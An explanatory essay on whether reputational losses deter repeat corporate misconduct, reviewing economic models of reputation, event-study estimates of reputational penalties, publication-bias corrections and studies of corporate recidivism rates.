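# Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Repeat Corporate Misconduct?

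## What is a reputational sanction, and how could it stop a firm from offending again?

A reputational sanction is any loss a firm suffers because people think worse of it after regulators, courts or journalists expose its misconduct. Customers may buy less, lenders may charge more, staff may leave and investors may sell their shares. These losses are separate from fines, damages and legal fees.

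The size of these losses matters for policy because a state might punish wrongdoers less if it can rely on the market to punish them. The law professor Iacobucci (2014) reports in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions* that some economists have even suggested that legal penalties have no place in certain settings. Their argument holds only if reputational losses change what firms do, and showing that the losses are large does not prove that they do.

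### Reputation as better terms of trade

In ordinary speech, a company's reputation is how well people in general speak of it. Hill (2019) uses a similar sense in *Marshalling Reputation to Minimize Problematic Business Conduct*, treating reputation as a collective judgement and asking what a good reputation should rule out.

Finance economists use the word more narrowly. In *The future of financial fraud*, Karpoff (2020) describes reputational capital as the stream of extra profit that a firm earns from honest dealing. It comes from the firm's trading partners, the customers, suppliers, lenders, investors and employees who deal with it directly. They offer better terms to a firm they trust. If investors believe a company's accounts, for instance, they pay more for its shares and bonds, so it raises money more cheaply than a company they suspect. A firm's reputation is worth as much as these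 better terms, and a sanction takes away some of that value.

A firm's public image can differ from its reputation among its trading partners. A maker of aircraft bolts may be unknown to the public but have a very valuable reputation among its six customers. Residents who never buy from a factory (usually called third parties) may hate it for polluting their river, while its customers and lenders keep trading with it because the pollution gives them no reason to expect worse treatment themselves. Iacobucci notes that several studies find significant losses only where the victim dealt directly with the offender.

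Iacobucci also separates two motives that are often confused in discussions of reputation. People may withdraw from an offender to protect themselves, and he uses "reputational sanction" only for this case. They may also set out to punish the offender, which he calls stigma. Punishing takes effort or sacrifice, so each person has a reason to leave it to others, whereas people avoid a supplier who cheats for their own sake. He therefore thinks self-protection is the more plausible force in large markets. A boycott still costs the firm money, though, and counts as a reputational sanction under the broader definition. So does the damage from naming and shaming, in which a regulator or campaign publishes a firm's identity and offence to hurt its standing.

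### Why the threat of lost trade might keep a firm honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would make a seller keep its promises if no court enforced them and its managers did not value honesty. In their model, a seller can make a good product or a cheap one, and buyers cannot tell which until they have paid. A seller that passes off the cheap product as the good one pockets the difference once. After that, every buyer knows and remembers, and the firm never again sells anything whose quality buyers must take on trust.

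Klein and Leffler show that the threat of losing customers is not always enough to keep a firm honest. In a perfectly competitive market, the price of a good product only just covers its cost. An honest firm earns no surplus, so it has nothing to lose when its buyers leave, and it will cheat. Honesty pays only if the price is far enough above cost. If an honest firm earns a surplus of H each period forever and the interest rate is r, that surplus is worth H/r today. A one-off cheating profit of C, arriving one period from now, is worth C/(1 + r). The firm therefore stays honest if C/H is less than (1 + r)/r. At an interest rate of 5%, that ratio is 21, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 periods' worth of honest surplus. Klein and Leffler trace the idea back to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earn more than other workers of equal skill "on account of the precious metals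 with which they are intrusted".

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result and added that the premium also repays the firm for what it spent on building its good name. The working paper behind that article, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the premium as a formula:

price = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

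Here c(q) is the cost of making the promised quality and c(q₀) is the cost of the worst quality a seller can get away with offering. r starts as the interest rate, but Shapiro shows that it grows when customers buy rarely, when defects take a long time to appear, when buyers are slow to change their minds, and when quality is hard to judge even after purchase, as with a safety feature. If buyers miss the true quality nine times in ten, the premium needed to keep the seller honest is ten times as large. Shapiro (1982) makes the general point in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputations reward quality only after a lag and so can work only imperfectly.

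Neither author's model explains why a firm would ever get caught, because in both the premium is just high enough to prevent cheating. Karpoff, drawing on the economist John Lott, argues that demand or costs can change before customers notice, so a premium that was once sufficient may no longer be high enough to prevent cheating. This could easily happen to a firm in a shrinking market, which has little future trade to protect.

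### The deterrence condition

Klein and Leffler assume that a cheat always gets caught and never gets sued. Karpoff sets their rule inside a more general one from the economist Gary Becker, who proposed in 1968 that people offend when they expect to gain more than they expect to lose. For a firm, this gives a simple condition. It refrains if

G < p × (L + R)

where G is the gain from the offence, p the chance of exposure, L the legal cost, and R the reputational penalty, which is the money value of the reputational sanction.

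General deterrence means that other firms refrain from misconduct because they saw one punished. Specific deterrence means that the punished firm itself refrains from offending again, and the question of repeat misconduct is mainly about specific deterrence. Recidivism is researchers' term for a further offence by a firm that has already been caught once, though they disagree on whether it has to be the same kind of offence. The condition also applies to the punished firm, but with different numbers. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

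| Situation | G | p | L | R | p × (L + R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with a good name | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 40 | 12 | refrains |
| Same firm after one exposure, with less reputation left to lose | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 8 | offends |
| After one exposure, with regulators watching more closely | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 20 | 12 | refrains |
| Firm with a good name that hides the offence better | 10 | 0.15 | 20 | 40 | 9 | offends |

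In the top row, a firm that calculates correctly does not offend. Suppose it offends anyway because a manager misjudged the odds, and a newspaper finds out. The most sensitive customers leave and lenders raise their rates. The firm now has less to lose from being caught again, so R falls to 20 and the same offence becomes profitable. With these numbers, the first punishment has made a second offence more likely, unless closer monitoring or a larger fine offsets the fall in R.

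Shapiro's formula gives one reason to doubt that this always happens. In his model, a firm with a worse reputation also charges lower prices, so it gains less by selling bad goods as good ones, and its gain and its potential loss shrink in the same proportion. Holding the gain, G, at 10 suits an offence like skipping inspections, where the saving does not depend on the firm's reputation.

The condition also makes some simplifications, such as multiplying both costs by the same p. In Iacobucci's model, trading partners always see what the firm did, and only the fine depends on whether anyone can prove it. With the second row's numbers, the expected cost is then 0.2 × 20 + 20, or 24, which easily deters the firm. A reputational sanction should therefore deter most when customers can see the misconduct for themselves, and much less when it takes an investigator to find it.

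Iacobucci's main result is that the reputational loss, R, depends on the legal penalty, L, so a legislator who doubles L cannot assume that R will stay the same. He imagines some firms that can obey a law cheaply and others that cannot. Under a moderate fine, only the low-cost firms obey, so an offence clearly distinguishes the offender from them and the reputational loss is largest. If the fine rises until every firm obeys, observers can no longer learn anything from obedience, and the reputational gap between a law-abiding firm and an offender narrows. If the fine starts so low that no firm obeys, raising it increases the reputational loss.

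Finally, managers act on how likely they think punishment is. The systematic review *Cognitive Biases and Moral-Regulatory Mechanisms in White-Collar Crime* finds that overconfident executives underestimate their chance of punishment and overestimate their ability to manage the reputational damage, although fewer studies have examined overconfidence than moral or personality factors.

### What a firm can do after exposure

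The money a firm loses to a reputational penalty is gone whatever it does next, so for a firm that weighs gains against losses, the past loss can affect the next decision only by changing one of the terms in the condition, or what managers believe about them. Exposure may teach managers that journalists are better at finding misconduct, or that customers care more about it, than they had supposed. It may also teach them that the damage fades.

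In Iacobucci's model, an offence reveals a firm's type, which never changes. Trade then moves from bad firms to good ones, which is useful, but no firm reforms. He argues that if firms could shed bad traits instantly and at no cost, observers would have little reason to hold one offence against them for long, and he takes the evidence of real reputational losses as a sign that such traits persist. A large penalty may therefore partly reflect trading partners' belief that the firm will carry on as before.

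The exposed firm has four courses open to it:

- It can change the practice that got it into trouble.
- It can make a symbolic response, meaning a visible policy, appointment or promise that leaves daily practice as it was. Organisation scholars call the gap between the two "decoupling".
- It can hide the conduct better, which lowers p and leaves G alone.
- It can do nothing and wait.

A reputational sanction achieves specific deterrence only if it leads the firm to change its practices. But a convincing symbolic response may win back trading partners just as well, and hiding misconduct better may leave the firm with a cleaner record than honest reform would.

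### Measuring the penalty: the event study

Researchers cannot observe the value of a reputation directly, so they estimate how much of it a firm loses when bad news breaks, usually with an event study. This method compares the firm's share return around the news with the return expected given the wider market's movement.

A hypothetical company is worth $1 billion, and a researcher estimates from past trading that its shares normally move one for one with the market. On the day a newspaper reports that the company falsified its accounts, the market falls 1% and the shares fall 9%. The 8% drop that the market does not explain is the "abnormal return", a loss of $80 million. Investors expect the company to pay $20 million of that in fines and settlements. Another $20 million is a correction for profits that did not exist, which would have happened even if nobody thought worse of the management.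 The remaining $40 million is the reputational penalty. Researchers average the results over many firms so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. For financial fraud, Karpoff reports average reputational losses several times the legal ones.

The reputational penalty is estimated as the fall in a firm's market value that remains after subtracting the fine and other direct losses, so any error in those amounts distorts it. The estimate is too high if investors expect a larger fine than the researcher does, or if the researcher doesn't subtract the profit the firm loses by ending the offence. It is too low if rumours lower the share price before the day the researcher measures from. The sample also leaves out firms that refrained from misconduct because they had a great deal to lose. Finally, the share price reflects what investors expect the scandal to cost, so researchers have to count the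 firm's later offences to learn whether it behaved better.

### Misconduct detected and misconduct committed

Offences are hard to count because researchers know about only those that regulators, courts or the press found. Karpoff compares three tallies of financial misconduct in the United States. New enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, rose until 2003 and then levelled off or dipped. Among firms that faced such actions, the number breaking the rules each year has fallen since the early 2000s. Yet investors filed 428 securities class actions in 2019, a record and nearly double the earlier average. He concludes that none of these counts reliably shows the trend in fraud, since all of them leave out frauds that nobody caught.

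The best-known attempt to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made frauds that had already begun more likely to surface. The method assumes that these clients had been cheating about as often as other companies, so comparing how many frauds surfaced in each group shows roughly how many normally stay hidden. Using this comparison, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimate that only one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that on average 10% of large listed firms commit securities fraud each year. They present the undetected share as a lower bound because even heavy scrutiny misses some cases. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* compares the 10% with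 earlier estimates of 10 to 18%.

The gap between offences committed and offences found matters most for repeat offending, because people look harder at a firm after it has been exposed. Suppose a firm commits six offences a year and inspectors find two. After a scandal, the inspectors visit more often and find two in every three. If the firm halves its offences to three, they still find two, and its record looks no better. If it keeps committing six but hides them well enough that inspectors find only one, its recorded offences fall by half. A count of later violations therefore doesn't show whether a firm has reformed. Measuring that requires data that don't depend on anyone deciding to look, such as continuous readings from a monitor in a factory chimney.

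## How much does exposure cost a firm, and does it matter who was harmed?

Researchers estimate a firm's reputational penalty by taking the fall in its market value and subtracting the losses that have other causes. In a 2012 book chapter, Karpoff reports that Xerox lost $5.0 billion in market value as investors learned that it had misreported its finances. Part of that value was inflation created by the false accounts. Karpoff's text implies that the inflation came to $1.039 billion, while his figure implies $1.139 billion. Subtracting the larger number gives the more cautious estimate of the reputational loss, about $3.9 billion before subtracting legal costs.

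Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, ran the same subtraction on a much larger scale. They collected all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation that US federal authorities opened between 1978 and 2002. News of a case came out in stages, from the first event that made investors suspicious to the announcement of an investigation, the charges and the outcome, and the whole process took more than four years on average. They added up the abnormal returns on the announcement days and left out the months in between, when many other things could move the shares. Shares in the 384 firms with the price and accounting data needed for the full calculation fell by 38% on average.

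To remove the effect of the false accounts, Karpoff and colleagues had to estimate what each firm would have been worth if it had reported honestly. Suppose a company has $100 million of real assets and investors pay $1.50 for each dollar of them, so it is worth $150 million. If its managers invent another $10 million of assets, its value rises to $165 million, and exposure removes the extra $15 million. For the real firms, Karpoff and colleagues estimated this inflation by multiplying the largest amount each one wrote off in any year of the enforcement period by the typical ratio of market value to assets in its industry.

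| Part of the loss, 384 firms | $ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Shareholder lawsuits | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Correction of false accounts | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Remainder, ascribed to reputation | 101.5 | 66.6% |
| Total | 152.5 | 100% |

The remainder is about 7.5 times the fines and lawsuits combined. Legal costs were low partly because most firms paid none. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 firms, and the median fine was $890,000.

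Multiplying the 38% loss in value by the two-thirds share attributed to reputation does not give a typical firm's reputational loss. The 38% gives every firm equal weight, while the shares in the table are based on total dollars, so the biggest companies dominate them. The average loss was $397 million, but the median was only $21 million. For 78 of the 384 firms, about one in five, the subtraction gave a reputational loss of zero or less.

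Karpoff and colleagues also found that, for each dollar by which a firm had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar on exposure and a further $3.08, of which 36 cents was legal cost and $2.71 was lost reputation. To apply the deterrence condition, suppose one fraud in three comes to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimate. The expected extra cost is then about $1.03 for each dollar of inflation. Someone who sold shares at the inflated price might gain up to a dollar, so the penalties only just outweigh the gain. With legal costs alone, the expected cost would be 12 cents. This calculation is rough, and it doesn't account for who bears the loss, which falls on whoever holds the shares when the news breaks. That may not be the person who gained.

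### Is the remainder really reputation?

Karpoff and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder includes the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new monitoring and controls. A firm would bear both even if its customers and lenders thought no less of it. The remainder also includes lawyers' fees, because the data cover only fines and settlements.

None of these items looks large enough to account for most of the reputational penalty. If the firms' unreported defence costs had equalled all their fines and settlements, the reputational penalty would still be more than 6.5 times the legal penalties. False accounts may also make investors pay too much for each dollar of assets, as well as overstating the assets themselves. If so, the correction for inflated share prices is too small. When the researchers raised the ratio of market value to assets by half to allow for this,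 the reputational penalty was still more than five times the legal penalties.

Failing companies are a harder problem, because managers may falsify accounts when the business is already in trouble. Of the 384 firms, 190 failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended. Among the 194 that survived, the share of the loss ascribed to reputation was higher, at 73%, which suggests that failing firms did not produce the result. But the survivors may also have been hiding a slump. If the slump is revealed along with the fraud, the stock price falls further because the business is worse than investors thought, and the method counts the extra fall as lost reputation unless it shows up in the write-offs.

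Differences in losses between firms give the reputational reading some support, but the evidence is thin. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts larger losses where a business depends on promises that no contract can spell out. Karpoff and colleagues found that the remainder was larger for firms that spend money on research and for firms with many intangible assets, such as brands and patents. The link with research spending is significant at the 5% level in one of their two models, and the link with intangible assets is significant in neither.

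### Cheated customers and polluted neighbours

If a firm's reputation matters only through the terms its trading partners offer, the firm should lose far more for cheating its customers than for pollution that harms strangers. Karpoff and Lott made this argument in 1993, and Alexander took it up in 1999. The theory is convenient to test because the same subtraction should leave a large reputational loss for cheating customers and almost none for polluting.

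Karpoff and Lott found that lost reputation made up more than 90% of the penalty firms bore for fraud, as the theory predicts. In 2005, Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly studied 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, share values fell by 0.62% on average. Legal penalties, including cleanup costs, averaged 2.26% of the violator's market value where the researchers could find them. Shares therefore fell by less than the legal penalties, perhaps because investors had expected part of them, and there was no sign of an additional reputational loss.

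First reports of an allegation cost firms 1.69%, and announcements of formal charges cost them 1.58%. When the researchers excluded cases that first came to light at settlement, they attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but that share was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The size of the loss did not vary with the type of harm but rose with the eventual fine, which is consistent with investors mostly estimating the fine.

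In the American studies, news of a case can emerge over several years, so researchers have to guess what fine investors expected at each point. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying British cases. Until about 2011, the Financial Services Authority, which then regulated British finance, normally kept an investigation secret until it had finished, then published the offence, the fine and any compensation in a single statement. Shareholders in Britain also hardly ever sued, so investors knew the full legal cost on the day of the statement.

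Armour and colleagues started from 341 announcements by the regulator and the London Stock Exchange. They dropped those about individuals and unlisted firms, then those where the news had leaked or other news had affected the result, which left 40. They measured the change in share price from the day before each announcement to the day after.

| Average, as % of market value | Offence hurt customers or investors (26 cases) | Offence hurt only third parties (14 cases) |
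|---|---|---|
| Share price reaction | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Remainder, ascribed to reputation | −2.31 | +0.43 |

The small gain in the right-hand column could easily be chance. The loss in the left-hand column is substantial, and fines cannot explain the difference between the columns, because they were larger for the offences that cost shareholders nothing.

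Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was 1.41% of market value and the average fine was 0.15%, which gives the widely quoted finding that the reputational loss is nine times the fine. The paper's conclusion applies this multiple to fines and compensation combined, but its own figures give only about five times for that total. Compensation can be much larger than the fine. In 2002 the regulator fined Abbey Life, a subsidiary of Lloyds, £1 million for mis-selling mortgage policies, and the compensation came to £140 million.

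Armour and colleagues tested whether the remainder was simply the profit lost by ending the offence. They compared offences that clearly raised profits with those that did not, such as losing track of customers' confidential data. The loss was no larger for the offences that clearly raised profits.

The third-party result is weaker than it looks, because it rests on 14 cases that vary so much that the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2% to a gain of about 2.5%. The offences in the two groups also differ in more than their victims. Half of the 14 were failures to report transactions properly, and four were weak checks against money laundering. Few bank customers would have been alarmed by either, so we can't infer from these cases how the market treats a firm that poisons or injures outsiders. Still, the difference between the two groups is statistically significant,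 and it agrees with the environmental study, which used different offences in a different country.

### Have environmental and social scandals become more expensive?

The environmental data end in 2000 and come from a single newspaper, which would favour newsworthy cases. Since then, sustainable investing has become common, social media lets complaints spread quickly, and some governments require firms to disclose their environmental record. Any of these changes could turn harm to outsiders into a cost for the firm. A fund that promises its clients clean investments might have to sell a polluter's shares, and a shopper who sees a video of a spill might pick another brand. In the theory's terms, both would then be trading partners who care about third parties. As Mirova notes, someone would have to repeat the study on recent violations to find out whether the old result still holds.

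The evidence on financial offences does not suggest a general rise in penalties. De Batz and Kočenda (2023), in *Financial Crime and Punishment*, gathered results published up to 2020 and found that measured market reactions had become slightly milder over time. Armour and colleagues did find larger losses after the crisis of 2007, but they trace most of the increase to three small companies on London's junior market. Neither finding concerns pollution or labour abuses, so they count only against the idea that investors have become harsher about all kinds of misconduct.

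Share prices are also a poor way to learn about shoppers, because they reflect what investors think customers will do, and investors may be wrong in either direction. Purchases before and after an incident are direct evidence, and they are most useful when the incident did not harm the buyers. In *Hacking corporate reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) study which stakeholders react to data breaches and to a broader set of incidents that affect a firm's environmental, social and governance record. Studying both is useful because a breach usually exposes the firm's own customers, while many environmental incidents hurt people who have never bought from it. If shoppers punish a breach but ignore a spill, the old rule holds. If they punish both, reputational sanctions can reach much more corporate misconduct.

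### Large losses are easier to publish

If researchers don't submit studies that find little or no fall in share price, or journals reject them, the average fall in published studies will be too large. De Batz and Kočenda tested for this bias with a meta-analysis, pooling 480 estimates from 111 studies. The studies covered about 32,500 financial offences in 17 countries.

The average published fall was 4.8% over the days around the news. Correcting for selective publication reduces it to 2.1%, so the published figure exaggerates the total fall a little over twofold. The study's claim that the literature exaggerates losses more than threefold refers to the average fall per day, which the correction reduces from 1.8% to 0.5%.

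These are total losses, before subtracting the effects of fines and corrected accounts. A lower estimate of the share-price fall doesn't change those effects, so it reduces the reputational loss by a larger proportion. If fines and corrections explain one percentage point of the fall, a total of 4.8% leaves 3.8% for reputation, and a total of 2.1% leaves 1.1%. Cutting the total by just over half therefore cuts the reputational loss by about 70%.

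The correction could also be too severe. Methods of this kind treat it as a possible sign of bias when small, imprecise studies report the biggest losses. But a researcher who studies a handful of cases may well have chosen the worst ones, where large losses would be real. De Batz and Kočenda do allow for differences in country and type of offence, and they find especially large losses for accounting fraud and American cases. That helps explain why the 38% in Karpoff and colleagues' study is so far above the pooled average, since their sample consists of American accounting cases serious enough for federal action. They also added up the falls from several announcements, while many studies measure one.

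When Armour and colleagues put back the cases they had excluded, which raises the number from 40 to 80, the loss for offences against customers and investors falls from 2.62% to 1.32%. The smaller loss is still statistically different from zero on one of their two tests, the one less affected by extreme cases, but not on the other. They also point to a large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith, which found smaller reputational losses than earlier work, and suggest that it included less serious cases. That is probably right, and it also means that the big multiples describe firms that regulators chose to pursue, not the average firm that gets into legal trouble.

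### Why some firms lose more than others

The rule about victims does not explain every case. *Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?* (Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen, 2018) begins with two carmakers. Volkswagen's shares collapsed in the week after American regulators revealed in September 2015 that it had fitted its cars with software to cheat emissions tests. General Motors lost 1.8% in the week after the US government sued it in 2014 over faulty ignition switches, which had been linked to 124 deaths. A simple version of the rule predicts that General Motors would lose more, since the dead included people in its own cars. But Volkswagen had also deceived its buyers and faced a huge recall, and the news came as a surprise, whereas investors may have known about the ignition switches before the lawsuit.

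Carberry and colleagues studied 345 acts of misconduct in Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium between 1995 and 2005. They coded 937 newspaper articles from the day each story broke and compared them with the share price over five days. The average fall was 1.41%, and accounting fraud brought the largest falls. The length of the coverage made no difference, but its content did. Holding other factors constant, the loss was about five percentage points larger when the first report mentioned a formal investigation than when the story broke at the verdict, and about three points larger when the report estimated the cost, such as a likely fine. The loss was also about three points larger for offences in the firm's home country than for offences abroad.

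Investors reacted much more harshly when the articles blamed the company itself, unless more than about 40% of the directors were independent of management. The paper interprets this as evidence that investors consider whether the firm can correct its own problems. If so, part of the reputational penalty reflects how investors expect the firm to behave in future, and a firm can reduce it by looking capable of reform. A board that is only nominally independent may be enough.

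In the British cases, the size of the payment had no detectable relationship with the reputational loss, even though regulators set larger fines for worse offences. Losses did rise with the fine in the environmental study, but they included the fine itself, so the two results are compatible. The British result is also compatible with Iacobucci's model, in which an offence is most revealing when the fine is moderate and less so when it is very large. A relationship that rises and then falls would not show up as a straight line, and 40 cases are too few to find the peak.

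Carberry and colleagues included, as a control variable, the number of articles about each firm's misconduct over the previous five years. This number did not affect how far the shares fell when a new offence came out. Shares should fall less after a second scandal if the first used up most of the firm's reputation, and more if investors lost patience with repeat offenders. They found neither pattern, although the two effects could be cancelling each other out.

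## How often do exposed firms offend again?

Estimates of the share of exposed firms that offend again range from about one in eight to about one in two. Researchers followed different kinds of firms for different lengths of time and defined a further offence differently, so the estimates mean little without details of the samples.

The most quoted figure comes from Clinard and Yeager's 1980 study of large American companies. According to Moore, Stuart and Pozner (2010), in *Avoiding the Consequences of Repeated Misconduct*, 38 of nearly 600 firms accounted for 52% of all violations charged over two years. Moore and colleagues call the 38 firms 13% of the sample, but 38 out of 600 is about 6%. The 13% would fit if they counted only the 290 or so firms that had faced any charge. The 52% figure shows that charges were concentrated in a few firms, but not whether those firms offended again after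 being punished, since a firm's charges could all have come at once.

Other studies follow firms from one exposure to the next. Davidson, Worrell and Lee (1994) checked whether companies accused of crimes in the 1970s were accused again in the 1980s. Moore and colleagues studied restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. Wang, Ashton and Jaafar (2023), in *Financial statement fraud, recidivism and punishment*, followed Chinese listed companies that regulators or stock exchanges had punished for false accounts. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, and Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, counted repeat offenders in US federal prosecutions.

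| Study | Firms followed | Period | What counts as a repeat | Share that repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Companies accused of crime in the 1970s | 1970s and 1980s | Another accusation | 51% |
| Wang and colleagues | 687 Chinese listed companies | 2007–2019 | Another sanction for false accounts | 32% |
| Moore and colleagues | 642 US companies | 1997–2006 | Another restatement | 30% |
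| Lund and Sarin | 272 listed parent companies | 2001–2018 | Another federal prosecution | 19% |
| Shirley | 184 listed US companies | 2001–2018 | Another federal prosecution | 12% |

The 30% and 12% are calculated from counts of firms reported by Moore and colleagues and by Shirley. The restatement figure includes some honest mistakes, because the government list behind it excluded routine corrections but kept unintentional errors.

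The two prosecution studies use the same registry for the same years, yet one study's repeat-offense rate is about 50% higher than the other's. A likely reason is that Lund and Sarin count foreign banks, while Shirley leaves them out. Prosecutors settled with UBS five times between 2009 and 2015 and with Barclays three times between 2010 and 2015.

All these shares probably understate how many firms ever offend again. A company that prosecutors first caught in 2017 had only a year to reappear in a sample that stops in 2018, and the sample omits offences that nobody found.

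### Why a high rate may not mean a bad firm

None of the five rates is compared with how often similar firms with clean records got into trouble over the same years, which would be the most useful comparison. Moore and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that more than half of all firms break the law at some point. If so, a company picked at random might have had roughly even odds of facing an accusation in the 1980s, and the 51% would be weak evidence about the effect of the earlier scandal.

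Large companies are more likely to be caught offending repeatedly, even if their managers are no more careless than anyone else's. Suppose that each factory in a country has a 1% chance each year of committing an offence that comes to light. Over ten years, a company with one factory has about a 10% chance of being caught. A company with 100 factories has a 63% chance of being caught in any single year, and will almost certainly be caught several times over ten years.

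Lund and Sarin found that repeat offenders were much larger than firms prosecuted once. They accept that large companies have more chances to offend and more trouble policing their staff, and that prosecutors get more attention for pursuing famous names. Repeat offenders paid larger fines on average, $256 million against $122 million, but these came to 0.22% of their assets, compared with 16.84% for one-time offenders. Lund and Sarin also suspect that large companies treat such fines as a cost of doing business and keep offending.

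That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it. Big companies tend to have small fines relative to their assets and also tend to reappear in the registry, both because they are big. The two would therefore go together even if fines had no effect. A few tiny companies with very large fines relative to their assets could also account for much of the 16.84%. Repeat offenders were also fined less, relative to their size, for later offences than for their first. This is stronger evidence because it compares each company with itself. Lund and Sarin offer several explanations, including that companies get better at negotiating with prosecutors.

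Lund and Sarin also report that repeat offenders' share of prosecutions rose from 7% in 2010 to 28% in 2011 and reached 50% in 2015. Some of the rise is automatic, because the registry starts in 2001 and no company could count as a repeat offender in its first year. They argue that this would produce a gradual increase, not a sudden jump, and they're probably right about 2011. But total prosecutions were falling, and a few banks that settled repeatedly after the financial crisis could have raised the share even if most companies behaved as before.

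Mergers raise a different problem, because they change who the offender is. Lund and Sarin assign a subsidiary's case to its parent if the parent owned it when the case settled. A parent can therefore be assigned a case for misconduct that took place before it bought the subsidiary, and a second case against any part of the group then makes the whole group a repeat offender.

Finally, a repeat sanction does not always mean that a firm chose to offend again after the first one. Wang and colleagues found that 30% of repeat sanctions came within a year of the previous one, and 54% within two years. But they measured the time between the sanctions, and the average fraud in their sample lasted 2.8 years, so some of the quick repeats probably punished conduct that began before the company was first caught. Those cases are not evidence of whether the first sanction worked, because the firm had not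 yet received it when the conduct began.

### What counts as offending again?

Researchers also disagree about how similar two offences must be to count as repeat offending. Lund and Sarin's earlier draft, *The Cost of Doing Business* (2020), opens with the Californian utility PG&E. One of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. In 2016 a jury convicted the company of several felonies. The court later fined it $3 million, the legal maximum, put it on probation for five years and made it pay for advertisements publicising its crimes. Less than two years after the sentence, PG&E's power lines caused a wildfire that killed 86 people.

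The fire counts as a repeat if the question is how the company looked after dangerous equipment, though a lawyer might call it a new kind of event because it involved different equipment and different rules. The court's advertisements were also limited as a reputational sanction, since households that depend on a utility for gas and power can't easily switch suppliers.

The disagreement is sharpest over antitrust violations such as price fixing. Gregory Werden, in *Recidivism, Multiple Offending, and Serial Offending in Antitrust* (2026), writes that repeat offending under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, was once common, but he sees no sign of it since 1999, when a court sentenced the first foreign national to go to prison under the act. Phelan, Golden and colleagues, in *Antitrust Recidivism* (2026), likewise argue that true reoffending is uncommon in the United States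 and that accounts of repeat cases often misdescribe them.

Connor reports in *Oceanic Disparities in Cartel-Recidivism Attitudes and Penalties* that European officials regard repeat cartel offending as a serious, large-scale problem, while American officials have moved from concern to denial.

Much of this gap comes from differing definitions, as Ratner and Madiraju explain in *99 Antitrust Problems* (2026). Enforcers call a company a recidivist if it offends again after a penalty, but many scholars define the term more broadly. A fuller text from the law firm Hausfeld traces how the broader definition spread. In 2010 Connor counted any company convicted of cartel conduct a second time, wherever and whenever the earlier violation took place, and he also attributed violations to companies that merged with or bought the offender. In 2016 Margaret Levenstein also counted firms found in a cartel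 after an investigation into an earlier one, even if they had not been fined before.

Suppose a company fixes the prices of hoses and rubber seals during the same ten years. Prosecutors uncover the hose cartel, and the company pays a fine. Three years later they uncover the seal cartel, which had ended before the fine. The company is a recidivist under Connor's definition but not under the enforcers' definition, because neither offence came after the fine.

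The enforcers' definition is better for judging whether punishment changes a firm's conduct, because it counts only offences the firm committed after it was penalised. The wider definition is more useful for measuring how common price-fixing is among large companies. Because cartels are secret, though, the narrow count depends heavily on detection. A record of no repeat offences since 1999 means that American authorities have found none that meet the definition. Werden attributes the record to much higher penalties for both companies and individuals. If the record is accurate and that explanation is right, formal punishment has deterred repeat offences, but this is not evidence about the effect of reputation.

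### Does a second exposure cost less?

Moore and colleagues used restatements to test whether a firm loses less from a second scandal than from its first. They argue that a first scandal lowers investors' expectations of a company, so a second one shocks them less. They call this a licensing effect because the disgraced firm can misbehave again with a smaller penalty.

Companies that restate several times tend to be larger than those that restate once, and more of their restatements involve fraud. Moore and colleagues therefore matched 141 companies that went on to restate again with 141 observations of similar companies that did not. They then ran an event study from two trading days before each announcement to one day after. Shares fell by 5.3% on average at a first restatement and by 1.95% at a later one. The median falls were closer, at 2.3% and 1.1%, so a minority of first restatements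 with very large falls accounts for a good part of the gap. After controlling for company size and the seriousness of the correction, shares still fell by 3.6 percentage points less at later restatements.

These are total falls in the share price, not reputational penalties. The study is a working-paper draft from January 2010 that its authors marked as not for citation, so its results are provisional.

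Davidson and colleagues studied share prices around 535 announcements of corporate crime. They seem to have found no significant reaction overall, but a significantly negative one for companies that had already been accused of other illegal activity.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Both studies find that investors mark down repeat offenders, and the 1.95% fall in the restatement study is statistically significant. The studies differ on first-time offenders, whom investors punished heavily for restatements but hardly at all for alleged crimes. The kind of news probably explains much of this difference. Investors learn from a first restatement that the profits they relied on were wrong and that other figures may be wrong too, while a later one may only finish correcting a problem they already know about. An accusation of crime gives them much less information about the accounts,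 and they may blame a rogue employee the first time and the company only after another accusation.

Survival may also matter, because a company has to stay listed to restate again, and the firms that investors punished hardest the first time may have gone bankrupt or been acquired. The matching does not fully solve this, since Moore and colleagues had no comparison group for the later restatements. In Carberry and colleagues' European sample, earlier coverage made no difference either way.

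Moore and colleagues did not test whether firms facing a smaller loss from a second scandal were more likely to offend again. Their repeat group included only companies that had reoffended, so the smaller loss after a second scandal does not show that firms reoffend because the loss is smaller.

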